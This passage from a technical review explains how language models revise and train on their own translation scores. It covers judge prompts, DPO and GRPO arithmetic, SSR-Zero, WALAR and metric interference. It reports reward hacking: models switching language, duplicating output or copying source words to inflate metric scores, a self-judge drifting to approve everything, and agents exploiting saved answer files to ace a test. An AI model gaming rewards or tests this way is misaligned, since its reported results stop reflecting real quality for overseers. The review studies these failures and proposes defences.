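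Wahi also tried to improve the code judge. Over four rounds of changes to its rubric and instructions, exact agreement with the reference ratings fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%. Wahi concludes that it is generally better to restrict how the judge responds than to give it more advice. But there were only 54 sets of code, so the final judge matched the reference ratings on just three more sets than the original, and a model had supplied those ratings for 39 of the 54.

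### Making the loop safer

Accurate outside feedback is the most direct remedy. Xu and colleagues replaced the model's own list of errors with one from InstructScore, a model that compares a translation with a human reference. This feedback gave GPT-4 the location, type and severity of each error but not the correct wording. GPT-4 could then correct its translation of the mice sentence, and the human score rose from −11 to −2 after one revision and to −1 after two. The final version included the phrase "4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic that were diabetic".

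A developer seldom has a human translation to compare against, but may be able to supply some of the missing knowledge, such as a glossary or a bilingual speaker's note about a difficult phrase. Unlike a complete reference translation, a glossary can be reused for many texts.

Using a separate judge to accept revisions avoids some of the self-preference, but it doesn't guarantee good decisions, as Park and Choi's results show. The reviser's ability also matters. When Qwen2.5 14B revised DeepSeek-V3's translations, their automatic score fell from 85.7 to 75.9 after one round. When DeepSeek-V3 revised Qwen's, the score rose from 64.8 to 83.1. Tan and colleagues' plain revision method kept every change, so it could not reject the weaker model's harmful ones. An acceptance judge could have kept the original translations if it had correctly rated them as better.

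A developer can also add fixed checks that the judge can't overrule. In Wahi's system, a program rejects a change to a prompt if it makes too many edits, adds too many examples, tells the model to use tools it shouldn't have, or breaks the required format. A model reviews the changes that pass, and then the system tests the new prompt and restores the old one if performance falls.

Wahi counts 13 rejected or reversed changes in about 50 rounds. Six of these passed both the program's checks and the model's review but then lowered the test results, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Testing the result therefore caught more bad changes than any single check on the text did. The 13 also include the deleted rubric, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it.

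For translation, a program could check that every number and name is still there, that the terms match a glossary, and that the output is in the right language. These checks are easy to run but catch only certain errors. A program that looked for the number four in the mice sentence would accept "four rats" as well as "four-month-old mice".

Wahi also recommends test cases that no honest system can pass. Some agents had found saved answer files and scored 47 out of 47 on a contract test, even though one of the expected answers was nonsense. Without access to the files, the same system scored 68.1%. A translation developer could similarly give the judge a few translations with the meaning reversed. If it rated one of them flawless, the developer would know not to trust its verdict on the others.

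Finally, a developer can limit the number of rounds. Wu, Aycock and Monz (2025), in *Please Translate Again*, asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash to translate English texts into eight languages and then to translate them again three times. Most of the improvement on separate trained metrics came from the first revision. Later rounds added little, and some made Gemini's translations slightly worse. In Tan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 revised one segment at a time, and its automatic score was 1.3 points above the first translation after one round, 2.3 after two, 1.8 after three and 2.0 after four.

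Later rounds are also riskier because fewer real improvements remain. Suppose a judge accepts 40% of bad revisions and 62.5% of good ones, like the stronger model in Park and Choi's study. If half of the revisions are bad, 39% of those it accepts will be bad. If 80% are bad, the figure rises to

(0.80 × 0.40) / (0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.625) = 72%.

The judge has become no worse, but most of the changes it accepts now do harm.

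Wahi limits each stage to three attempts for another reason. Each rejection gives the reviser more information about what the judge accepts, so a change that passes on the third attempt may satisfy the judge without improving the text. For translation, one or two revisions seem a sensible default, with the first draft kept so that a person or a separate judge can still choose it.

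## Training a model on its own scores

A model revising one text has only a few judgments to use, but a model trained on its own scores learns from thousands, so random mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose a judge picks the better of two translations only 60% of the time, and 100 pairs all differ on the same point, such as whether the translation keeps a date. If the judge's errors are independent, there is about a 97% chance that it will favour keeping the date in most of the pairs. A mediocre judge may therefore be good enough to learn from, as long as it doesn't keep making the same mistake.

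Self-rewarding training is cheap because it needs few or no human ratings. A model that judges itself may also become a better judge as it learns, whereas a separate reward model usually stays fixed while the model it trains improves.

### The original method

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced the method using Llama 2 70B. They first trained it on 3,200 English questions with human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of scored answers, keeping only examples whose scores matched human rankings. Then they repeated this cycle:

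1. a separate, fixed model writes new questions;
2. the model being trained writes four answers to each;
3. it scores each answer out of 5 three times, and the scores are averaged;
4. the answers with the highest and lowest averages form a pair, unless they tie;
5. training makes the better-scoring answer more likely and the other less likely.

The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares the new model's probabilities with those of the model before training:

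margin = β × [log(new / old probability of the preferred answer) − log(new / old probability of the rejected answer)]

loss = −log[1 / (1 + e^(−margin))].

Training lowers the loss by widening the margin. At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. DPO uses only which answer scored higher, so scores of 5 and 4 have the same effect as scores of 5 and 1.

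Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds of training on self-scored pairs. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then to 20.44%. They also report that the model became better at judging answers, so each version could produce better training pairs for the next. They expected this effect to level off in practice. The first round added 5.44 points and the second added 5.06, so two rounds are too few to show when that would happen.

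The model did not improve at maths or logical reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues took as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. The process also had some outside help from human rankings at the start and from Claude 2, which compared successive versions during training to help decide when to stop.

### Translation without references or human ratings

*SSR-Zero* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest bilingual test of this kind of training. It started with Qwen2.5-7B, a model without instruction training, and gave it 6,565 English and 6,565 Chinese sentences to translate. The sentences came from a bilingual collection, but the training didn't use the matching translations. For each sentence, the model wrote 16 translations and scored each from 0 to 100, using a version of the GEMBA-DA prompt with an instruction to think before answering.

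The reward has two parts:

reward = score / 100 + 1, if the output has the required format

reward = 0, if it doesn't.

A program checks the format of each translation, and the model scores the translation. A correctly formatted translation that the model scores at 85 earns 1.85 points, with 1 for the format and 0.85 for the score. The prompt also tells the judge to give a score of zero if the translation is in the wrong language, includes irrelevant content or offers several versions. This works only if the judge detects the problem and follows the instruction. Even then, a correctly formatted translation in the wrong language earns 1 point.

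### Why flattering every translation makes no difference

Yang and colleagues trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each translation with the others of the same sentence. Its advantage is

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

Suppose a group contains four translations with self-scores of 80, 85, 90 and 95. The average is 87.5 and the standard deviation is 5.59, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the last two translations more likely and the first two less likely. Dividing the scores by 100 and adding 1 for the format doesn't change the advantages. Adding 10 points to every score wouldn't change them either, if the scale had no upper limit.

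Scoring each translation relative to its group removes much of the self-preference described earlier, because all the translations in a group come from the same model. If the judge scores them all too high by the same amount, the error cancels out, but a bias towards one translation doesn't. Suppose four translations deserve 80, 85, 90 and 95, but the judge's bias towards a particular phrase raises the first score to 100. The advantages are then 1.34, −1.34, −0.45 and 0.45, so training reinforces the worst translation most strongly.

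Inflating every score by the same amount can also do harm near the top of the scale. If scores are capped at 100, adding 10 points to each gives 90, 95, 100 and 100, and the model can no longer learn that the fourth translation is better than the third. If every translation gets 100, the model learns nothing about quality from the group.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small errors. Scores of 90, 90, 90 and 91 give the last translation an advantage of 1.73, although one point may be noise. As a model's translations become more alike, more of what it learns may come from such differences.

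The advantages then determine how training changes the model. For each translation, GRPO tries to increase the smaller of

(new / old probability) × advantage

and the same product with the ratio kept between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a translation with a positive advantage gives the model no further incentive once its probability has risen by 20%. This keeps any single update from changing the model too much. GRPO usually also penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point, but Yang and colleagues set this penalty to zero because they got better results without it.

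Format errors can outweigh differences in quality. If three translations score 80, 85 and 90 and the fourth has the wrong format, the four advantages are 0.51, 0.58, 0.64 and −1.73. The model then learns much more about the format than about which of the three translations is best. This matters for interpreting the results because a model without instruction training may lose many points by answering in the wrong format.

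### How much the translations improved

The table compares different sources of training scores. Each figure averages two trained metrics, XCOMET-XXL and COMETKiwi-XXL, over three test sets.

| Source of the training scores | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.97 | 75.29 |
| Frozen copy of the model | 86.75 | 83.96 |
| Frozen copy, with a reference | 87.19 | 85.01 |
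| The model itself | 87.37 | 86.39 |
| The model itself, with a reference | 87.73 | 85.25 |
| COMETKiwi | 87.90 | 86.75 |
| The model itself and COMET | 88.00 | 87.19 |

Training on its own scores improved the model's translation by 18.11% into English and 14.74% into Chinese. These gains look large partly because the starting model was poor at following instructions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size that was trained to follow instructions, scored 85.19 into English and 81.82 into Chinese. The self-trained model scored 2.6% and 5.6% higher than that.

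On XCOMET-XXL alone, adding a single example to the prompt also raised the untrained model's score from 79.52 to 89.39 for translation into English and from 79.06 to 84.37 into Chinese. Self-rewarding training reached 92.64 and 90.01 respectively. One example was therefore enough for about three quarters of the improvement from training into English and half of it into Chinese. This supports Yang and colleagues' view that the model could already translate better than its first attempts suggested. But using up to ten examples added little more, so training achieved gains that examples alone did not.

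The comparison with the frozen copy is the best evidence for letting the judge learn. Both judges started with the same weights, but the frozen one didn't change during training. The self-judge led by 0.6 points on translation into English and 2.4 on translation into Chinese. Yang and colleagues suggest that learning to translate also made the model a better judge. They didn't measure its judging accuracy, so it may instead have become better at following the scoring instructions or giving its score in a usable format.

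COMETKiwi, which was trained on human ratings, produced slightly better results than the self-judge. But metric interference may have helped it, since the evaluation used a larger version of the same metric. SSR-Zero didn't train on either of the metrics used to evaluate it, which makes its improvement more convincing. The table leaves out COMET used on its own because its published scores exactly match Gemini 1.5 Pro's, probably through a copying error. It also leaves out a frozen Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judge, whose published scores are identical with and without a reference.

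The method also worked with a weaker judge. The 3-billion-parameter version's score for translation into Chinese rose from 43.43 to 81.35, above the 76.48 of the instruction-trained model of the same size. Although the 7-billion-parameter model trained only on English and Chinese, it beat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by an average of 3.2 points on XCOMET-XXL across 33 languages. However, its average for translation into English was 0.1 points lower.

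Two bilingual annotators checked a small part of the results, rating 200 translations in each direction between English and Chinese. They gave SSR-Zero 85.65 into Chinese and 91.05 into English, compared with 82.90 and 89.69 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After adjustment for differences between the annotators, SSR-Zero led by 0.15 and 0.10 standard deviations. These leads are only 1.5 and 1.1 standard errors, by a rough calculation that counts each text once and treats the two sets of ratings as independent. The human ratings favor SSR-Zero, as the metrics do, but they are weak confirmation.

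### Gujarati and Kazakh

In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues used 3,000 sentences in each of two languages with less training text. The table shows COMETKiwi-XXL scores, which don't depend on a reference translation.

| Direction | Untrained model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Self-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Gujarati | 15.01 | 19.36 | 23.47 |
| English to Kazakh | 16.26 | 18.33 | 79.05 |
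| Gujarati to English | 48.02 | 66.95 | 68.31 |
| Kazakh to English | 58.50 | 68.11 | 70.68 |

Yang and colleagues report an average improvement of 227% for translation out of English. Kazakh accounts for about 88% of it, while the Gujarati translations remained very poor. For translation into English, the self-trained model was only slightly better than the instruction-trained one.

The improvement in Kazakh is hard to interpret. The XCOMET-XXL score, which did use a reference, also rose, from 10.25 to 59.06. The untrained model may often have answered in the wrong language or format, and training may have corrected this. That would be useful, but it wouldn't mean the model had learned much Kazakh. Nobody who reads Kazakh checked the translations, so the only evidence comes from trained metrics.

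### What the self-judge missed

The self-judge detected some clear errors, including a mistranslated name, but it also gave some wrong scores. It gave 100 to an awkward Chinese translation of a sentence about television ratings, though Yang and colleagues thought the translation deserved about 85. It gave 80 to a correct translation because it wrongly flagged a passenger's nationality as missing. Occasional false alarms like this may average out, but training can't correct a judge that regularly misses awkward Chinese.

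After about 300 updates, the model began putting unnecessary quotation marks around its translations. Its own scores didn't prevent this, and its performance on outside metrics for translation into Chinese began to fall. Yang and colleagues attribute the fall to the quotation marks, so the translations themselves may not have become worse. The problem didn't appear when they added COMET to the reward, but COMET compares translations with human references, so that version needs the bilingual data that SSR-Zero was meant to avoid.

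The instruction to think before answering also had little effect. The model's responses shrank from about 200 tokens to 60–70, and the thinking usually just restated the translation task.

### Using the stronger language as the better example

A developer can also create training pairs without asking the model for a verdict. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving*, used the fact that models usually answer better in English than in other languages. To create pairs in English and Russian, they

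1. gave the model the same question in both languages and let it answer in each;
2. had it translate its English answer into Russian and its Russian answer into English;
3. labelled the answer that began in English as the better one in both languages;
4. trained the model on the pairs with DPO, plus a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer.

The method assumes that the English answer is better and that translation won't reverse the ranking. To test this, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 100 pairs in each language. The table shows, in percent, how often GPT-4 agreed with the label, followed by the win rates of the model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, against GPT-4 Turbo.

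| Language | GPT-4 agreed with the label | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72 | 24.9 | 30.1 | 34.1 |
| Spanish | 57 | 18.1 | 21.8 | 21.2 |
| French | 60 | 14.2 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| German | 70 | 8.7 | 16.9 | 16.0 |
| Russian | 74 | 7.8 | 18.0 | 19.3 |

The model improved even in Spanish, where GPT-4 disagreed with 43% of the labels. Many of its early failures were also easy to identify, because it often answered Russian and Japanese questions in the wrong language. When it answered a Russian question in English, a Russian translation of that answer was better simply because it was in Russian.

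The model's English improved in both rounds, although the preferred English answers were its own. It could learn from the contrast with the worse answers translated from other languages. When Yang and colleagues trained it to imitate translated English answers, with no rejected answers, its average win rate was 18.3%, compared with 22.2% for their method, and its English got worse.

The benefits extended to languages outside the training data. In Chinese, the new model's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 32.2 points after the first round, and the second version led the first by 22.4 points. On maths problems, accuracy rose by an average of 11.6 points in the training languages and 16.2 points in five others. But the maths method required an answer key, because Yang and colleagues kept only problems that the model had answered correctly in English. Some of the improvement also came from answering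 in the right language more often.

The method provides less training signal as the model's weaker languages catch up. The average win rate rose by 6.1 points in the first round but only 1.3 in the second, and the win rates in Spanish and German fell slightly. If the model eventually answered equally well in every language, the labels would be no more accurate than chance.

This kind of training also works badly if the model can barely write the weaker language. In a test with GPT-4o as the judge, two rounds raised the win rate from 2.8% to 28.1% in Thai, but only from 1.1% to 4.5% in Bengali and from 1.0% to 2.1% in Swahili. Using Google Translate for the translations helped somewhat, raising the Swahili rate to 3.5%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't make up for a lack of text in the language when the model was first built.

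The assumption about English can also fail on particular questions. An English answer about local politics in Karnataka might be more fluent than the Kannada answer but less accurate. The method would still label the English answer as better, because it ranks answers only by their original language.

### Applying English preferences to other languages

Some of the same researchers later developed a method that scores each answer separately. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, began with a version of Llama 3 8B that had learned English preferences through DPO. Such a model gives preferred kinds of answer a higher probability than it did before DPO, so the change in probability can serve as a score:

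reward = β × log(probability after DPO / probability before DPO) − α × length.

If DPO made one answer eight times as likely and another of the same length twice as likely, the first gets the higher score. To score a Spanish answer, Yang and colleagues pair it with the English version of the question and an instruction to answer in Spanish. The model writes ten answers to each question, and the ones with the highest and lowest scores become a training pair.

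This method assumes that the model learned sound preferences in English and can apply them to answers in another language. It doesn't assume that English answers are better. The English preferences came from a collection of AI feedback, so the method still depends on outside judgements, though it needs no new ones for each language.

GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the resulting pairs on average across English and four other languages. When the question was in the same language as the answer, agreement fell to 59%. When the model translated the answers into English before scoring them, agreement was 46–48% in the four non-English languages, slightly worse than chance.

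That last result seems to conflict with the earlier method, which depends on translation preserving the order of two answers. But that method compared answers that began in different languages and often differed greatly in quality. Here both answers began in the same language, so a small translation error could more easily reverse the order.

After two rounds, the average win rate rose from 13.7% to 26.4%. But the answers also became about a third longer, and judges tend to favour long answers. Adjusted for length, the win rate rose from 12.3% to 18.2%, less than half as many percentage points. In the same setting, the earlier method reached 17.0% without the adjustment and 13.9% with it.

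The choice of comparison model also affected the results. In the second round, Yang and colleagues measured the change in probability from either the original model before DPO or the model produced by the first round. Using the original model gave shorter answers and an adjusted win rate of 18.2%, against 16.7% with the first-round model. They suggest that keeping the comparison model fixed makes it harder for the model being trained to keep reinforcing its own new tendencies.

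The method raised win rates from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. These figures aren't adjusted for response length. Yang and colleagues also warn that a mistaken English reward would misdirect training in every language, and they leave cultural differences in preferences to future work.

### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give a mathematical account of why repeated self-rewarding needn't collapse. In their analysis, the model doesn't read its answer and give a verdict. The reward is simply

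reward = log(probability that the model gives to the answer).

The reward is higher for answers the model was more likely to write, so training on it makes likely answers even more likely. In the ideal case, each round raises each answer's probability to the power 1 + β and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger β allows a bigger change.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.40 to a translation about four rats, 0.35 to a correct one about four-month-old mice, and 0.25 to a third translation. With β = 1, the probabilities are 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18 after one round, and 0.58, 0.34 and 0.09 after two. The model has become more confident in the wrong translation. If the correct translation had started with the highest probability, the same process would have helped.

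Fu and colleagues measure the starting model's confidence with

κ = average of (1 / probability of the model's likeliest answer).

A model that gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.01 on every question has a κ of 100. Longer answers raise κ quickly. If the most likely answer has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.005, and κ is about 194.

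They prove that, in the hardest cases, the failure rate after one round is at least about

√(κ × log(number of possible models) / number of samples),

leaving out some smaller factors. Four times as many samples would halve this limit. "Failure" means that the trained model gives its own likeliest answer a probability of 0.5 or less. They chose this threshold because a model that picks the likeliest token at each step can then miss the likeliest complete answer.

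Fu and colleagues report a more encouraging result for repeated rounds. The error shrinks in proportion to 1 / √(number of samples), and the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. They assume that training can reach the best model for this reward, and that the most likely answer always has at least some minimum probability and is clearly more probable than the next one.

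The guarantee therefore covers confidence and stability, not whether the most likely answer is correct. A model that gave "four rats" a probability of 0.9 would still count as a success. Fu and colleagues cite work in which rewards of this kind beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks, so probability can be a useful guide when a model is usually right. If the model usually misreads a phrase, the same reward would reinforce the mistake.

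The guarantee also doesn't cover methods that prompt a model for a verdict, such as SSR-Zero or the original method by Yuan and colleagues. A prompted judge may favour likely text, but it can also find an error when it rereads a translation that the same model has just written, as SSR-Zero's judge did with the mistranslated name. The theory doesn't include this rereading, so it can't predict how often rereading will correct an error or miss one.

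## How training against a judge goes wrong

Training against a judge can cause worse problems than SSR-Zero's unnecessary quotation marks. Training makes a translation model more likely to write whatever its judge scores highly, including text scored highly by mistake. If a few practice translations are in Korean instead of Chinese and the judge doesn't detect the error, the next version of the model may write more Korean. This is reward hacking, which doesn't require any intention to cheat.

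### High scores for the wrong language

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained translation models on source sentences alone. A separate metric, MetricX, served as the judge, and here it scored each translation against only the source. The table shows four bad outputs for an English sentence about gymnastics that should have been translated into Chinese. MetricX scores run from −25 to 0, and xCOMET scores normally run from 0 to 100.

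| Output | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Korean translation | −2.36 | 97.90 |
| Chinese translation with invented content | −2.05 | 81.06 |
| Chinese translation written out twice | −2.91 | 89.97 |
| English paraphrase | −3.08 | −99.19 (as printed) |

The score of −99.19 is probably a misprint, because every other xCOMET score in the paper lies between 0 and 100. If the intended value was 99.19, the untranslated sentence got the highest xCOMET score of the four. Liu and colleagues also report that a metric gave a perfect score to a source sentence copied unchanged.

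MetricX receives the source and the translation but not the name of the target language, so it can give a good Korean translation a high score even when the task called for another language. It can also take a reference translation, which follows the translation in its input. When a model writes its translation twice, the second copy sits where a reference would, and the first copy matches it. After training on MetricX scores, a very small Qwen model wrote every translation twice, though larger models didn't.

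Liu and colleagues then trained LLaMAX3 8B, a multilingual model, with different rewards. The table shows the results for translation out of and into seven languages. It uses spBLEU, a version of BLEU designed for many languages. Reference translations averaged 62 tokens.

| Training reward | Wrong language | Average tokens | spBLEU, out of | spBLEU, into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 18.81 |
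| MetricX | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 3.27 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 13.71 |
| Full reward | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 20.87 |

Training with MetricX alone turned an occasional fault into the model's normal behaviour. A language detector or a token count would have revealed the problem.

### Repairing the reward

The full reward, called WALAR, is

reward = −25, if the translation is in the wrong language

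reward = MetricX score + 20 × word-alignment score, otherwise.

A program calculates the word-alignment score by pairing words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. The score is an F1 that combines the share of the translation's words that have a partner with the share of the source's words that do. Invented content lowers the first share, and omissions lower the second. Suppose a faithful translation gets −3 from MetricX and 0.8 for alignment, while one with an invented clause gets −2 and 0.6. The translation with the invented clause scores higher on MetricX alone, but the full reward is 13 for the faithful translation and 10 for the other.

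The word-alignment score created a new fault because a word copied from the source aligns perfectly with itself. A model could raise its reward by leaving English words in its Chinese, and the language detector often missed such mixed text. Liu and colleagues therefore removed the foreign segments before calculating the score. This suits ordinary translation, but it would give the Chinese programmer from the earlier example no credit for "function" and "bug".

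The version with only the language check had a subtler fault. It added content to its translations, which was the main reason its spBLEU was about six to seven points lower than with the full reward, even though its xCOMET scores were slightly higher. When a trained metric rises and word overlap falls this much, a developer should read some of the translations.

Across 1,414 translation directions, the full reward raised LLaMAX3's spBLEU from 17.27 to 19.49 and its xCOMET score from 64.97 to 71.34. Its average score from Gemini 3 Flash, an additional judge, rose from 57.25 to 67.03. The benefit varied by model, and Qwen3 8B gained only 0.5 points of spBLEU. NLLB-200, a much smaller model built for translation, had a higher spBLEU than any of them, at 24.32.

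MetricX scores also improved, from −7.42 to −5.40, but MetricX had supplied the training reward. Using reference translations in the evaluation makes some of its faults less likely but doesn't make it independent. The human evaluation is therefore more convincing. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, native speakers preferred the trained model's translation in 42% of cases and the original model's in 24%, with the rest ties. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. These are only two of the 1,414 directions, and the annotators didn't compare models trained with different rewards, so their preferences don't show how much the word-alignment score contributed.

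### A judge that approves everything

When the model being trained is also the judge, training can raise the reward by changing the judge. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a model checked its own answers against a list of requirements. The same weights produced the answers and the verdicts, so the reward could rise because the answers improved or because the checking became more lenient.

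Without safeguards, the judge became more lenient. The model's accuracy on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 training steps, while the reward went up. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse. Once the judge approves everything, the rewards no longer differ, so the model can't learn from them.

A developer can detect growing leniency in a judge by regularly giving it answers known to be bad and measuring how many it accepts. Dash and colleagues' remedy is to keep training the model on verdicts with known labels and to penalize it for approving items indiscriminately. They describe such safeguards as essential, but SSR-Zero improved on outside metrics while judging itself, so collapse isn't inevitable. A frozen copy of the model used as the judge can't become more lenient during training, though it keeps whatever faults it started with.

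### Using the same metric to improve and to evaluate

Even when training works, the metric behind it can exaggerate the improvement. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) measured this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, mostly with separate trained metrics. In one experiment, they trained copies of a small Gemma model on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by taking those with the highest scores on a metric. The table shows the results for English–Chinese. Lower is better for MetricX, and higher is better for the others.

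| Examples chosen by | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 24.36 |
| COMETKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 26.57 |
| xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 26.13 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 24.04 |

Each trained metric gave its best score to the model trained on the examples that metric had selected. Selecting examples probably helped, because nearly every score is better than with random examples. But these scores can't show which selection was best.

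The distortion was stronger when a metric was used to choose the translations themselves. Pombal and colleagues had a translation model, Tower-v2 7B, translate each English sentence into Chinese 20 times and used COMET to pick one version. The average COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38, while chrF fell from 43.23 to 39.75. The same problem occurred with language-model judges. When Prometheus 2 was used to choose among Chinese–English translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

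Part of the fall in chrF may come from chrF underrating good translations, but COMET scores were also distorted relative to human scores. Even the COMET-picked translations with no change in chrF gained almost two COMET points on average. When COMET is not also used to pick the translations, a lead of that size normally means that people prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time. In the 2024 WMT competition, a system that used COMET to pick translations came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation.

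Switching to another metric isn't always enough. BLEURT and COMET learned from similar data, and picking translations with BLEURT also distorted COMET scores, though less severely. Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which

1. takes translations that COMET had no part in choosing;
2. learns to predict their COMET scores from their scores on other metrics;
3. uses the same relationship to predict COMET scores for the affected system;
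4. replaces the system's actual COMET scores with the predictions.

If COMET gives a translation 88 but usually gives 86 to translations with similar scores on the other metrics, the correction lowers the 88 to about 86. The correction helped little. Agreement with human rankings, measured by soft pairwise accuracy, rose only from 0.8277 to 0.8278, and from 0.6775 to 0.6846 among the strongest systems. One version reached 0.8656, but that figure may be optimistic because Pombal and colleagues tried many combinations of metrics and training systems on the same data.

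Interference affects how much a claim of self-improvement should count. WALAR's higher MetricX score is weak evidence of better translation, and its higher xCOMET score is only somewhat stronger evidence, since the two metrics share some faults. Word overlap is a better check, but Liu and colleagues used spBLEU, a word-overlap metric, to choose the weight of 20 for word alignment, so it also had some influence on the model. The rising self-scores in the revision loops described earlier are weaker evidence still, because the same model chose each revision and measured the improvement.

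### Mistakes that the writer and the judge share

Training can't remove an error that the judge never detects. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) calls the share of a model's errors that its judge accepts the blind-spot rate, and describes a loop in which a separate model does the judging. Suppose a translation model makes 100 errors in a set of texts and the judge detects 60 of them. If each round of training removes half of the detectable errors and leaves the others alone, the numbers are:

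| | Errors the judge detects | Errors it misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| After one round | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| After two rounds | 15 | 40 | 55 |

The judge counts 75% fewer errors, but the actual number has fallen by only 45%. The judge also now misses 73% of the remaining errors, up from 40%. Training the model on accepted translations can make the problem worse, because the 40 undetected errors become examples for it to imitate.

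The blind spot is likely to be larger when the model judges itself. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which of six models had written them. Even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were, the study found that models were consistently more likely to accept wrong answers they had written themselves. The test didn't involve translation, but a model that misreads a Yoruba phrase both when translating and when judging would also be more likely to accept its own mistake.

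Training can also go wrong when rewards depend on the model's confidence. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes self-confirming loops, in which training reinforces the errors a model is most sure about. It cites *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) for the mechanism. When a model judges its own answers and gives confident ones higher rewards, it rewards its confident mistakes too highly.

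That study's remedy is to estimate the reward from several models' answers. For example, suppose three models each answer a question ten times, and each answer's reward is the share of attempts that produced it.

| | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 20% |
| Second model | 20% | 60% |
| Third model | 30% | 50% |
| Average | 40% | 43% |

The first model on its own would learn the wrong answer, but the average slightly favours the correct one. Averaging works only if the other models don't share the mistake, as with a panel of judges.

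A belief that the model holds almost every time is especially hard to correct. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) planted misreadings of task specifications in a model and tested whether a self-improvement loop would remove them. The loop kept tasks of medium difficulty, a common choice because the model can learn from the contrast between success and failure. But this selection kept the loop from correcting beliefs that the model held nearly 100% of the time.

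Translation training can have a similar problem even with a perfect judge. If all 16 translations of the Yoruba sentence mention four rats, they all lose the same points, so comparing them can't teach the model that the sentence is about four-month-old mice unless someone adds a correct translation to the group. To find out whether such errors remain, a developer can keep a small set of texts out of training and have a bilingual person score the model's translations of them after each round. If the judge's scores rise and the person's don't, the two may be measuring different errors.

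### Loss of variety and model collapse

A model can also lose correct ways of saying things. Suppose it uses an uncommon but correct Yoruba expression in 1% of the places where it would fit. A sample of 100 such places has a 37% chance of not containing the expression. A model trained only on that sample may stop using it, leaving the next model no examples to learn from. Over many rounds, this loss of rare text can become model collapse, in which output quality also deteriorates.

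This can happen without a judge, but a judge that prefers familiar wording, whether the model itself or a separate metric, could speed it up. Languages with little training text may be at greater risk, because models often repeated themselves in the Bemba and Aymara texts described earlier. The tasks can also become less varied, as in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, where the model that generated them produced a narrower range over successive rounds.

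Average scores are a poor warning sign because they can rise while variety falls. Counting different words and constructions is more useful, as is checking whether several translations of the same sentence are becoming more alike. Chen and colleagues also cite work in which first-attempt accuracy rose and then collapsed although the tasks hadn't changed, so a good result after two rounds doesn't guarantee a good result after ten.

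Researchers disagree about whether adding real data prevents collapse. Chen and colleagues' survey cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained repeatedly on their own output lost rare material and degenerated. It also cites Zenil (2026), who argues that decline follows if the share of outside information falls towards zero. That share can fall even when the amount of real data stays the same. If a developer has 10,000 human translations and adds 90,000 generated ones in each round, keeping all the earlier ones, the human share falls from 10% in the first round to 5.3% in the second and 1.1% in the tenth. Keeping the share at 10% would avoid Zenil's condition, but it might still not prevent collapse.

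Other researchers cited in the survey treat collapse as an engineering problem. In one study, models trained on tasks they had generated did not collapse if developers controlled what entered the training data and kept the reward tied to something outside the model. Chen and colleagues conclude that completely closed loops degrade, but that practical systems needn't be completely closed. Nobody has established how much outside information is enough to prevent degradation.

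For translation, the kind of outside information probably matters too. Human-written English source sentences, like those used in SSR-Zero, help keep the subject matter varied, but they can't expose a model to an uncommon Chinese expression that it has stopped using.

### One threshold over several rounds

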